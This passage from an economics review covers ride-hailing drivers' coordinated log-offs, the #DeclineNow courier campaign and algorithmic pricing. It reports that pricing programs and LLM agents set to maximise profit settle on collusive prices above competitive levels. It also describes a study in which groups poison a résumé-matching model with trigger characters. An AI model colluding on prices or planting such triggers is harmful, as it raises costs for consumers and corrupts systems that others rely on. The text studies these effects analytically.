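Tripathy and colleagues find that drivers are most likely to collude when riders are moderately sensitive to waiting. In the example, colluding drivers keep cars scarce, so riders always face a utilisation of 0.8. The more riders dislike waiting, the more of them leave, and once s is above about 0.40, the extra pay per trip no longer makes up for the lost trips.

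There can be a lower limit for two reasons. If riders hardly mind waiting, so many may request trips that the surge price applies anyway, and drivers have no need to log off. Or the base price may already bring in so many trips that a surge would only put riders off. Neither applies in the example, where collusion is profitable even at s = 0. But with 40 registered drivers instead of 100, the surge price applies without log-offs until s reaches about 0.18, and collusion is profitable from there to about 0.58.

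The lower part of that range is doubtful. The model allows utilisation above 1, which would mean that drivers complete more trips than they have time for. With 40 drivers and s at 0.2, utilisation at the base price is 1.22. The problem is worse in the dissertation's illustration, where the settings at an arrival rate of 1 imply a base-price utilisation of more than 2 wherever collusion is possible. The upper limit in the 100-driver example is unaffected, since utilisation there never exceeds 1.

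Tripathy suggests that moderate sensitivity is typical of airports and concert venues, where people have few alternatives. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured s at such a place.

### Who gains

In the example, drivers and the platform gain from collusion and riders lose. Platform revenue rises by about a quarter, from 3.70 to 4.65, although the number of trips falls by more than a third. Drivers gain about 1.4 in total, after allowing for the minimum each would have accepted. Riders' surplus falls by 10.6, more than four times the combined gain of drivers and the platform.

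When drivers get the same share of the base and surge prices, they and the platform each take a fixed percentage of total fares, so they gain or lose together. Drivers can gain while the platform loses only if they receive a larger share during a surge. In the dissertation's illustration, drivers get 80% of the base price and 90% of the surge price. The platform's cut therefore falls from 20% to 10% during a surge, and total fares would have to more than double for it to gain. Drivers gain if total fares stay above about 89% of their former level.

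Tripathy suggests that these gains may explain why platforms have not acted more forcefully against log-offs. This explanation is a reasonable guess, but the model is not evidence that any company has made this calculation, and Uber's threats to close drivers' accounts count against the explanation.

The platform's gain also depends on its having set the base price too low. The shortage itself is pure waste, but the log-offs raise a price that should have been higher anyway. As the table shows, the platform, the drivers and the riders would all do better with a permanent price of 0.5 and everyone online than they do under collusion.

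In a later paper, *Hiding in plain sight*, Bai, Heese and Tripathy (2023) model a platform that sets its prices knowing that drivers may collude. They find that collusion can substantially harm both the platform and its customers, especially when potential demand is high and few drivers are nearby. The claim that platforms may profit from log-offs is therefore best read as applying to platforms with rigid, badly chosen prices. Such platforms may well exist, since Tripathy and co-authors say that companies rarely change their pricing rules.

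### Would anyone cheat?

In the turn-taking model, no driver ever skips a turn offline, although the gain from doing so would be large. A driver who stayed online throughout the surge would earn 2 × 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.60 instead of 0.37, provided the others kept the surge going. If the punishment is a return to 0.33, the condition for stable collusion given earlier requires a discount factor of at least 0.85. That may be realistic if the others notice a skipped turn within minutes, but drivers in a car park cannot easily see whose app is on.

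The temptation to stay online while others log off is even greater in the 160-driver airport. Schröder and colleagues calculate that the group earns most when 91 drivers are offline and the other 69 carry passengers at about $27 a trip. Those 69 make roughly $33 an hour while the rest make nothing, for an average of $14.39 an hour. If the drivers took turns offline, one who always stayed online would earn more than twice that average.

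The order in which drivers get passengers affects which of them are tempted to stay online while others switch off. In the earlier example of 150 drivers waiting for 20 passengers, now with the simulation's $16 base fare and $20 maximum surge, suppose 149 have switched off. If the platform picks drivers at random, the one still online is sure to get $35, while switching off would bring a 20-in-150 chance of $36, worth $4.80 on average. But if the platform keeps a queue and counts offline time, a driver at the front will get a passenger either way and gains nothing by staying online. Drivers at the back gain most, since they can jump ahead of everyone who is offline.

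Yu and colleagues do allow drivers to defect, and they prove that logging off together can still be a Nash equilibrium. In their model, drivers are scattered around a district and the platform changes the price gradually. All drivers go offline when the price falls to a lower limit and return when it reaches an upper one. Nobody wants to return early, because a lone online driver would be sent to passengers all over the district and spend too long reaching them. This deterrent is much weaker in an airport car park, the setting of the best-known log-offs, because every driver there is the same short distance from the terminal. The proof is therefore more convincing for city centres than for airports.

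### Do drivers gain at all?

Yu and colleagues also find that drivers may be worse off in the cycle than in a steady market where the price and the number of waiting drivers are best for riders and drivers combined. They measure drivers' surplus as what drivers earn on top of the base payment for their costs, minus the cost of waiting. In their main example, the steady price is 0.8 and the cycle runs between 0.3 and 0.9. Drivers' surplus per unit of time falls from 0.7325 in the steady market to 0.1610 in the cycle, while riders' surplus rises from 0.1 to 0.2375. In a second example, where the price rises twice as fast as it falls, drivers' surplus falls from 0.56 to 0.2584.

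The loss arises because drivers accumulate while they are offline. When they all return at 0.9, the platform cuts the price to find passengers for them, and many get trips at well below 0.8. They have also waited longer. The paper proves that the same happens in any stable cycle if the market is dense enough for pick-ups to be quick, under fairly mild conditions on what riders will pay.

The apparent contradiction with the other models comes from one assumption. In the model of Yu and colleagues, drivers arrive at a fixed rate and all eventually take a passenger, so logging off changes when trips happen but not how many there are. Colluding drivers therefore cannot cut output and have little to gain. In the turn-taking model, by contrast, they cut trips from 59 to 37, and in the airport calculation about 30% of riders leave. Whether real drivers gain should therefore depend on whether they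 are willing to lose passengers for good, not just make them wait.

The comparison with an ideal market is also demanding. Drivers who believe the normal fare is far too low will compare a surge with that fare, not with the fare an economist would recommend. The gain to riders is doubtful too, as the paper acknowledges. In its model, riders leave at once if no car is available, but real riders may wait.

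### How much drivers need to know

Wang and Fielbaum point out that models of log-offs assume drivers know the pricing rule and respond with perfect rationality. Real drivers do not know the formula, but in the turn-taking example a rough idea of it could be enough. The surge starts only if at most 23 drivers are online, and with any number from 15 to 23 online, drivers earn more than the 0.33 they would get without colluding. At 20, for instance, they earn 0.36. Keeping too many drivers offline reduces their earnings only slightly, while keeping too few offline means they give up trips without getting a surge.

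Drivers can also find the right number by trial and error, since the app shows them the fare. Yu and colleagues note that once drivers have agreed when to leave and return, the surge displayed in the app is the only signal they need. The lookout at Reagan National who watched the fare used the same information. Taking turns would require more than watching the fare, because each driver in the example would have to stay offline until 14 other trips had finished, and someone would have to count them.

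### A second platform

All these models have one platform. *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms under competition*, a thesis from Queen's University, studies collusion together with competition between platforms, a combination that, according to the thesis, earlier work had not studied. It models a game between drivers who care about earnings and riders who care about price and waiting time, and includes the congestion that users impose on one another.

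Competition between Uber and Lyft could make withholding either harder or easier. Riders who see a surge on Uber can open Lyft, which makes them more sensitive to price, and in the two-driver game that was enough to turn a dominant strategy into a prisoner's dilemma. Lyft drivers would also free ride by picking up the passengers whom Uber drivers turned away. To prevent this, drivers would have to log off both apps, as they did at Reagan National, according to the television report. On the other hand, a driver who uses both apps can earn on Lyft while logged off Uber, and so gives up much less income by withholding than the drivers in any of these models, who earn nothing while they wait.

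## Models of couriers who decline low offers

The #DeclineNow couriers at DoorDash, an American food delivery company, stayed online and declined individual orders. Declining an order raises the pay for that order only, whereas logging off at an airport raises the fare for everyone nearby, so the two tactics differ in who can free ride.

### The #DeclineNow campaign

According to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who drove for DoorDash in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, noticed that when one driver declined an order, the platform offered it to another for slightly more. Drivers on forums often put the increase at $0.25 per refusal. In October 2019 Levy and Kanelopoulos started a Facebook group that urged drivers to reject any delivery paying less than $7, when DoorDash's minimum was $3. By April 2021 the group had about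 40,000 members.

This was explicit coordination, since members named a price and pressed one another to hold to it. Moderators suspended people who questioned the $7 rule, and one former moderator claimed to have suspended hundreds. But moderators could punish members only for what they wrote, so a driver who praised the campaign and quietly accepted a $4 order probably ran little risk of suspension.

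#DeclineNow members said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg News found no reliable way to measure this. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reported an informal test in which drivers who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before expenses and drivers who chose their orders made $21.15. Sigg and colleagues cite this as evidence that the strategy works. The test suggests that choosy drivers earn more, but not that refusals led DoorDash to raise its offers, because the choosy drivers may have waited for orders that already paid well.

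### The path of one order

In Sigg and colleagues' model, which is based on the campaign, one order arrives every minute and the platform offers it to a random idle courier. Couriers outside the campaign accept any pay, while participants decline anything below the threshold. After each refusal, the platform raises the pay by a fixed step and offers the order to a random idle courier again, possibly the one who just refused. A courier who accepts is busy for 30 minutes.

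The paper sets the base pay at $4, the threshold at $7 and the step at $0.25. Participants must decline an order 12 times before it pays $7, so a participant gets it only if the platform picks participants 13 times in a row. If q is the share of idle couriers who take part,

chance that a participant gets the order = q¹³

This probability is about 0.25 when 90% of idle couriers take part and about 0.0001 when half do. Otherwise a non-participant takes the order, often after the offer has risen part of the way. For example, if participants refuse the order three times first, the non-participant gets $4.75.

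A lower threshold would be much easier to reach. Four refusals raise the pay to $5, and if 90% of couriers take part, a participant would get the order at that price 59% of the time. Adding $0.50 per refusal would also increase the chance of a participant getting the order at $7, from 25% to 48%.

The $0.25 figure is therefore important, but it comes only from drivers' posts. DoorDash's *How Dasher Pay Works* confirms that base pay is higher for offers that are "less popular with Dashers", but does not mention a fixed step or say that pay rises with every refusal.

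### When couriers are scarce

With one order a minute and 30 minutes per delivery, the platform needs 30 couriers. If it has 30 or fewer, each gets a new order as soon as the last one is done and completes two an hour. Sigg and colleagues assume a delivery costs the courier $3.60, which is six miles at $0.60 a mile. After that cost, a non-participant earns $0.40 on a $4 order, or $0.80 an hour, and a participant earns $3.40 on a $7 order, or $6.80 an hour. They prove that a courier always gains the difference between these hourly earnings by taking part, which is $6 an hour here.

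It also proves that a courier gains nothing by free riding in this situation. At most one courier is idle at a time, so nobody else has refused the order first, and a non-participant gets only the $4. In the two-driver game, by contrast, a driver who stayed online could collect a fare that the other had raised.

Both results depend on the platform offering the same order to the same idle courier 13 times in a row. If it did, a courier who refused alone would earn the extra $6 an hour, and couriers would not need a campaign. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of #DeclineNow, in which a refusal raises pay only for the next driver, so a driver acting alone cannot benefit.

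Evidence on where refused orders go is limited. The driver blog Ridesharing Driver quotes a message in which DoorDash said it had paused a driver's session so that others could see the declined orders first. If refused orders go to other couriers, those who accept everything could collect the increases even when couriers are scarce, and the $6 advantage would shrink or disappear. On the other hand, James Farrar, founder of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, wrote in 2023 that Deliveroo had raised its offer for one job from £6.04 to £9.20 during 90 minutes of refusals. The extra £3.16 is poor pay for a 90-minute wait if the courier has no other work in the meantime.

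### When there are too many couriers

With 60 couriers, half are idle at any moment and free riding becomes profitable. The table gives hourly earnings after costs under the model's rules. The figures for 60 couriers are approximate.

| Couriers | Share taking part | Participant | Non-participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | – | $0.80 |
| 30 | Half | $6.80 | $0.80 |
| 60 | None | – | $0.40 |
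| 60 | 10% | $0.00 | $0.50 |
| 60 | Half | $0.90 | $2.30 |
| 60 | 90% | $3.10 | $3.20 |

When half of the 60 couriers take part, free riders deliver about 1.7 orders an hour at an average of almost $5. Participants get $7 an order but deliver only about one every four hours. They get even that many because free riders are usually out on deliveries, so participants make up about 85% of the idle couriers.

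Larger groups do better because free riders can complete only a limited number of orders. If 54 of the 60 couriers take part, the other six can complete at most 6 of every 30 orders, so participants are sure of at least 80%. If only 30 take part, the other 30 could complete every order, so participants aren't guaranteed any. Sigg and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that participants earn more than free riders if the surplus of couriers is small enough for the size of the group. The limit also depends on costs and on how much of the increase goes to free riders. In their simulations, participants lost this advantage close to the limit given by the theorem.

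The paper's remaining theorem is that a campaign always raises average earnings across all couriers. In the scarce market, the average rises by $6 times the share taking part, so by $3 when half do. With 60 couriers and half taking part, it rises from $0.40 an hour to about $1.60. The theorem follows almost directly from the assumptions, because couriers deliver the same number of orders at the same cost and no order pays less than before. Any increase is therefore a transfer from the platform. But participants can still lose. With 60 couriers and 10% taking part, participants earn nothing, when they would have made $0.40 an hour without the campaign.

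These results change little if the platform considers only ten randomly chosen idle couriers for each order, as it might if it offered orders only to nearby couriers. Participants then do slightly better.

Real platforms often seem to have a large surplus of workers. Sigg and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing in a large Asian city that had 200 to 650 drivers for fewer than 75 jobs. With a surplus like that, a campaign would need almost every driver to take part. Platforms can also add to the surplus. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg News that companies pay bonuses to attract new drivers, who don't know about the campaign and act "like the scabs".

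### Working in shifts

Sigg and colleagues suggest that participants reduce the surplus of couriers by working at different times. In the market with 60 couriers, 54 take part. If they split into three shifts, 18 participants work at a time alongside the six free riders. With only 24 couriers on the road, the market is short of workers, and participants earn $6.80 an hour instead of about $3.10.

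Customers are worse off because those 24 couriers can deliver only 48 of the 60 orders that arrive each hour, and in the model nobody delivers the other 12. A real platform that lost a fifth of its orders would probably recruit more couriers.

Shifts also leave fewer participants to refuse each order. With 150 couriers, half of them participants, four shifts would reduce the number of participants working at any time from 75 to about 19. These 19 would be a fifth of the couriers on the road, and the 75 free riders could easily deliver every order without them. In the simulations, shifts help participants only when the group is large enough, and the share of couriers who must participate rises with the total number of couriers.

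The proposal spreads six-hour shifts over the whole day and assumes that orders arrive at a constant rate. Food orders presumably cluster around lunch and dinner, so whoever took the early-morning shift would earn very little. Agreeing on a rota also takes more organisation than telling drivers to decline low offers, and the paper suggests that they would need an app for it.

### How platforms, customers and new couriers respond

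In the model, 12 refusals take no time and have no consequences for the couriers who make them. DoorDash told Bloomberg News that drivers are free to reject orders but that coordinated declining slows deliveries, and customers may well cancel if their food is late.

Platforms can also penalise refusals. An, Garin and Kovak (2025) note in *Delivering Higher Pay?* that drivers who turn down tasks typically get fewer and less desirable offers. DoorDash counts acceptance rates towards a rating that gives drivers priority for high-paying orders (*Overall Dasher Rating*). It is stricter with drivers who choose hourly pay, who may decline only one offer an hour before that mode ends (*Earn by Time mode*). Even mild penalties could hurt a campaign badly. If they reduced participants' share of offers from 90% to 80%, the chance that a participant gets a given order at $7 would fall from 25% to about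 5%.

The model omits tips, although An and colleagues find that they make up 52% to 62% of drivers' earnings per task on the major delivery platforms. DoorDash shows drivers only a guaranteed minimum before they accept, so a driver who rejects a $6 offer may be turning down an order that would have paid $10. Vice reported that some #DeclineNow members used an old version of the app to see the full amount.

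The model also fixes the number of orders and couriers. Seattle's minimum base payment for each delivery, introduced in January 2024, provides good evidence on what happens to both when pay rises. An and colleagues compared drivers who had mostly worked in the city with drivers elsewhere in Washington State. NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* (2026) summarises the results. Average base pay per task rose from $5.37 to $12.52, but tips fell, and the most active existing drivers completed at least 20% fewer tasks a month and waited about five minutes longer between tasks. Within three months, newcomers were doing most of the deliveries, and the active drivers' monthly earnings had returned to about their original level.

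Similarly, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) found in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* that after Uber raised fares, drivers' hourly earnings rose at first but returned to about the old level in roughly two months, as drivers worked longer hours and passengers took fewer trips.

Delivery companies responded to Seattle's law by adding fees of about $5 to orders, and some stopped customers from tipping at checkout, which accounts for part of the loss. A courier campaign would probably raise pay by less than a law and provoke a weaker response. But a successful campaign would still attract new couriers through higher pay and put off customers through higher prices. Both effects would leave more couriers per order, so a market that was short of couriers when the campaign began could become one where couriers gain by free riding. The theorem about average earnings is therefore best read as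 a short-run result.

### Mistakes and rival groups

More recent research looks at groups whose members make mistakes or have conflicting aims, but it concerns software that learns from users' data, not pay rules. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, trained a program to match résumés to jobs. A group tried to make the program link a particular character to a chosen job by inserting the character every 20 words in résumés labelled with that job. When some members used the wrong character and the wrong label, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. A group making up 0.25% of the population with a 10% error rate did better than one twice as large with a 40% error rate.

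The larger group in that comparison had more members who followed the instructions correctly, but it did worse because the program also learned from the mistakes. A fixed pay rule does not adapt, so a courier who accepts a low offer by mistake affects only that order. But an order must be refused 12 times to reach $7, so even if every idle courier took part, an error rate of one in ten would mean that only 28% of orders got there.

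Groups can also reduce each other's success. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* that two groups that each succeeded almost every time alone could see their success rates fall to about 25% when both acted at once, although some pairs helped each other. Some groups clashed by accident because the software treated their different characters as the same one.

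Couriers with a lower threshold would undercut those with a higher one. Suppose one group holds out for $7 and another for $5. By declining lower offers, the $5 group helps push the pay for an order up to $5, but its members then accept it and the $7 group gets nothing. Such splits seem likely, since some drivers have already objected that a single national minimum ignored local differences in costs and in the number of orders.

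## Sellers' own pricing software in simulations and market data

Sellers who set prices with their own software may be able to keep prices high without the Facebook group, named price and moderators that the #DeclineNow couriers needed to hold out for higher pay. In simulations, pricing programs often end up charging prices above the competitive level even though they exchange no messages. Studies of German petrol stations, Amazon sellers and American landlords find signs of something similar in real markets. Researchers disagree about whether this is tacit collusion.

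### How a pricing program learns

Much of this research uses Q-learning, a method by which a program finds out through trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each price it could charge. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and pricing as well as possible afterwards. In every period the program goes through four steps:

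1. It looks up the current state, such as the prices that both sellers charged last time.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest Q-value in that row, but sometimes explores by picking a price at random.
3. It observes its profit and the new state.
4. It updates the cell it has just used and leaves the others alone.

The update is

new Q-value = (1 − α) × old Q-value + α × (profit + δ × highest Q-value in the new state)

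where α, the learning rate, is the weight on new information and δ is the discount factor.

Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Two sellers have been charging $10, and one program's Q-values for staying at $10 and for cutting to $9 are both 100. Staying earns 6 and leads back to the same state, so its new Q-value is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (6 + 0.95 × 100) = 100.15. Cutting earns 9, but the rival then cuts too, and the best Q-value in the resulting state is 90. The new Q-value for cutting is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (9 + 0.95 × 90), about 99.2. Although cutting earned more at first, its Q-value is now lower than the one for staying, so the program will tend to stay at $10.

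### Two programs that keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two such programs in a simulated market for similar products. Each program chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. The programs remembered only the last pair of prices, which gives 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 cells. They chose prices entirely at random at first, and the share of random choices then fell towards zero. A session normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and each experiment had 1,000 sessions.

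The researchers measured the result as

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 means competition and 1 means perfect collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which exploration faded, and the average gain was always between 70% and 90%. In the version they examined most closely it was 85%, falling to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

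High profits could mean only that the programs had failed to learn to undercut each other. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could punish the other, most of the profit gain disappeared.

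The programs learned very slowly, taking about 850,000 periods at typical settings. That is 19 months at one price a minute and more than 2,300 years at one a day. Prices began to rise much earlier, but the study evaluated the programs only on their final results, so it did not count the costly mistakes they made while learning.

### Punishment, coincidence or design

The apparent punishment may be partly an automatic reaction to any price change. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) cites work by Epivent and Lambin in which such programs "punished" price rises as well as price cuts, although a seller has no reason to punish a rival for charging more. But Calvano and colleagues found that after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back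 to familiar prices.

Programs can also reach high prices when punishment is impossible. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied bandit algorithms, which track only their own choices and payoffs and have no information that a rival exists. Two of these algorithms played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. When neither made random choices, they always ended up at the high price.

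The payoffs from the two-driver prisoner's dilemma show why, if charging a high price replaces switching off. Two identical programs with no randomness choose the same price in every round. Each earns 10 when both charge the high price and 4 when both charge the low price, and neither learns that charging the low price against the high one earns 18. Programs that keep experimenting at random do learn this, and Douglas and colleagues prove that for a broad class of them the high price does not last. Programs that gradually stop experimenting can end up at either price.

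In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) find the same dependence on exploration when sellers estimate noisy demand without considering rivals' prices. In one example, the competitive price is about 1.56 and the collusive price 2.08. Of three runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between. With enough sustained exploration, prices settle at the competitive level. Ignoring rivals' prices is also a poor way to collude, because sellers who consider them earn more than those who don't.

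In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond to an earlier critique of this kind by arguing that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. This is compatible with the bandit results because the paper's Q-learning programs, unlike bandits, can store a rival's price and respond to it. High prices in these simulations seem to have at least two causes, only one of which fits the definition of tacit collusion.

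Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, focus on the people who design the software. In their model, each of two designers picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from 1,000 combinations. The programs then compete for 40,000 rounds, and profits earned during learning count towards the designers' results. The researchers simulated all one million pairings. When each designer picks the best response to the other's choice, prices are only slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices require the designers to choose settings jointly, which the researchers regard as explicit collusion.

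The finding weakens the claim that independent firms will collude by accident. But real designers cannot test a thousand settings against a rival's program, and two firms might use similar settings because they followed the same textbook. A software company that sells to both competitors is more worrying, since it can choose their settings jointly without the sellers talking to each other.

Whether pricing programs collude also depends on when they update their prices. Most simulations have the programs change prices at the same moment or in strict turns. Conjeaud and colleagues let two Q-learning programs update at random times and varied how often the updates coincided. Programs without memory stopped colluding when they rarely updated together. Programs that knew only the rival's average price since their own last update colluded only when updates often coincided, while those that could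 see the rival's current price colluded almost regardless of timing. Online shops and petrol stations often publish their current prices, so conditions there are better for collusion than in markets where sellers learn of price cuts late.

### Language models as sellers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, settle on high prices much faster. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit in a two-seller market. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few dozen periods, though small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose.

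Lee then tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers with reasoning set to the minimum. Each market ran 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods for six of the 11 combinations.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
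| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Profit alone is a poor measure of collusion. The GPT sellers, for example, earned less than competing sellers would have because their prices had drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left. In four of the all-Gemini runs, all the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit.

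Punishment seems to explain little of why prices stayed high. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini agents cut their own prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts. A rival could exploit their passivity, since a seller who cut to 1.50 while three others held the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Something like this happened in the mixed markets, where Gemini did most to keep prices high but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Drivers free ride in the same way when they stay online while colleagues hold out for a surge. More capable models might behave differently from the cheap ones Lee tested.

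### Petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change in real time, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had detailed price data. They had no record of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. According to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the team measured how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, around the time such software became widely available.

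Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to any one station. On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%, but margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and the increase was almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

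An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), gives more detail on markets with two stations. When both adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, and when only one did, they did not change. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which fits programs that need time to learn. (The 28% in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) comes from a still older draft.)

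Better demand forecasts are an unlikely explanation, since they should also have helped stations without competitors. Other explanations are harder to rule out. A brand may have changed its pricing strategy when it introduced software, which would undermine the prediction from brand adoption. Competing stations may also have bought the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, and Clark and Ershov say that the data do not show which software each station used.

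Software could also raise prices without learning to collude. When both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The method identifies adopters by their fast responses, which explains part of this result but not the difference between cuts and rises. A station whose rival matches every cut at once wins few customers by cutting, so even a fixed matching rule would discourage competition. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, argue more generally that common features of pricing algorithms can produce supracompetitive prices without collusion.

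Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had a record of which software each Swedish station used and when, which the German study lacked. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. Their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is compatible with the German result, because with so few adopters most AI stations presumably faced rivals without AI, and margins in Germany did not rise in that situation either.

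### Amazon sellers and predictable rivals

Many sellers on Amazon use repricers, programs that automatically change a seller's prices in response to competitors. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers who started using one cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by almost 10%. Some sellers may have bought a repricer because they had already decided to compete harder, so the software may not have caused the whole drop.

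Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies to escape such price wars. Suppose one shop's software always charges a cent less than its cheapest rival. If the rival does the same, the price falls to cost. But if the rival resets its price from $20 to $40, the first shop follows to $39.99, and the two can undercut each other slowly before the next reset. The shops don't need an agreement, but the resetting shop needs a good guess about the other's rule. Musolff proves that, in equilibrium, a seller who resets against an undercutting rival sets the top and bottom of the price cycle.

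In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. Musolff's model suggests that the average price over a cycle would equal the monopoly price. However, such cycles were rare, and the sample probably overstated how common they are on Amazon as a whole because it covered only products where at least one seller used a repricer.

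In a 2023 lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon itself exploited rivals' pricing rules through a program called Project Nessie. It says the program raised Amazon's prices on products where it predicted that other online shops would follow, kept those prices high once the shops had done so, and brought in more than $1 billion. Amazon says that the project was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it dropped the program years ago. The court later scheduled the trial for February 2027. If the allegation is correct, Amazon used the same basic idea as the resetting sellers, but with enough market power to move prices across many shops.

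Predictable rules do not always raise prices. In the experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people undercut predictable algorithmic prices, which discouraged others from adopting the algorithm. Rules can also interact in ways that help nobody. In 2011, two simple programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million.

### Apartment rents

American landlords often buy software that recommends rents, most of it from one company, RealPage. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified the users from archived industry surveys, press releases and management companies' social media profiles, and compared rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used such software.

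Part of the software's effect came from better forecasting. During the 2008–2010 recession, landlords who used it charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and filled more flats, which is the opposite of what a cartel would do. During the recovery they charged more and left more flats empty, which could mean either that they had noticed the stronger demand or that they were coordinating.

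Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities switch between buildings when rents change. They used this to calculate the mark-ups landlords would choose if each maximised its own profit, and if users of the same software maximised their joint profit. They subtracted each mark-up from the actual rent to get an implied cost, then tested which set of costs was more plausible. The test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of the same software, but they found no significant coordination between users of different products. They estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the rent of each of 4.2 million flats. That comes to about $1.3 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion given in the paper.

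Other estimates differ widely. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). Its estimate was $70 a month, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Both figures depend heavily on assumptions about what landlords would have charged without the software.

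Calder-Wang and Kim stress that their test can detect prices that look coordinated but cannot show that landlords coordinated them, and that they never saw the algorithm. Pooled data might raise rents just by giving each landlord a better picture of demand. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) set out to test this possibility in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. According to a PYMNTS article, a landlord acting alone may also leave a flat empty for a while in the hope of finding a tenant who will pay more. Higher rents with more empty flats therefore do not prove collusion.

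### From shops and landlords to drivers

Sellers who use resetting strategies, like the drivers at Reagan National, have worked out how someone else's software responds to a signal, and they produce that signal on purpose. The sellers set a high price, and the drivers create a sudden lack of available cars. Neither group needs to know the exact formula, so hiding the code would not be enough to prevent either tactic.

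A shop that sets its own price can raise it alone, see within minutes whether its rival follows, and lower it again if not. One driver among 150 cannot test a higher fare this way, because drivers can choose only whether to be available. A shop with a single rival can also punish a price cut by matching it, which hurts only the two of them. If drivers plan to stay offline together and one stays online, the others can punish that driver only by coming back online, which lowers the fare for everyone who kept to the plan.

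Drivers also know less about each other than Calvano and colleagues' programs, which see exactly what the rival charged. A driver sees the fare and perhaps some parked cars. The evidence for high prices is strongest in markets with two or three sellers, and an airport has far more drivers than that.

Landlords are a closer match to Uber drivers, because a landlord who keeps flats empty is withholding supply, as a driver does by going offline. However, landlords pay RealPage to find profitable rents for them, and it can recommend rents for many buildings at once. Uber's algorithm serves Uber, and drivers have no shared software that recommends when each of them should go offline.

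## Laboratory markets with human sellers and pricing algorithms

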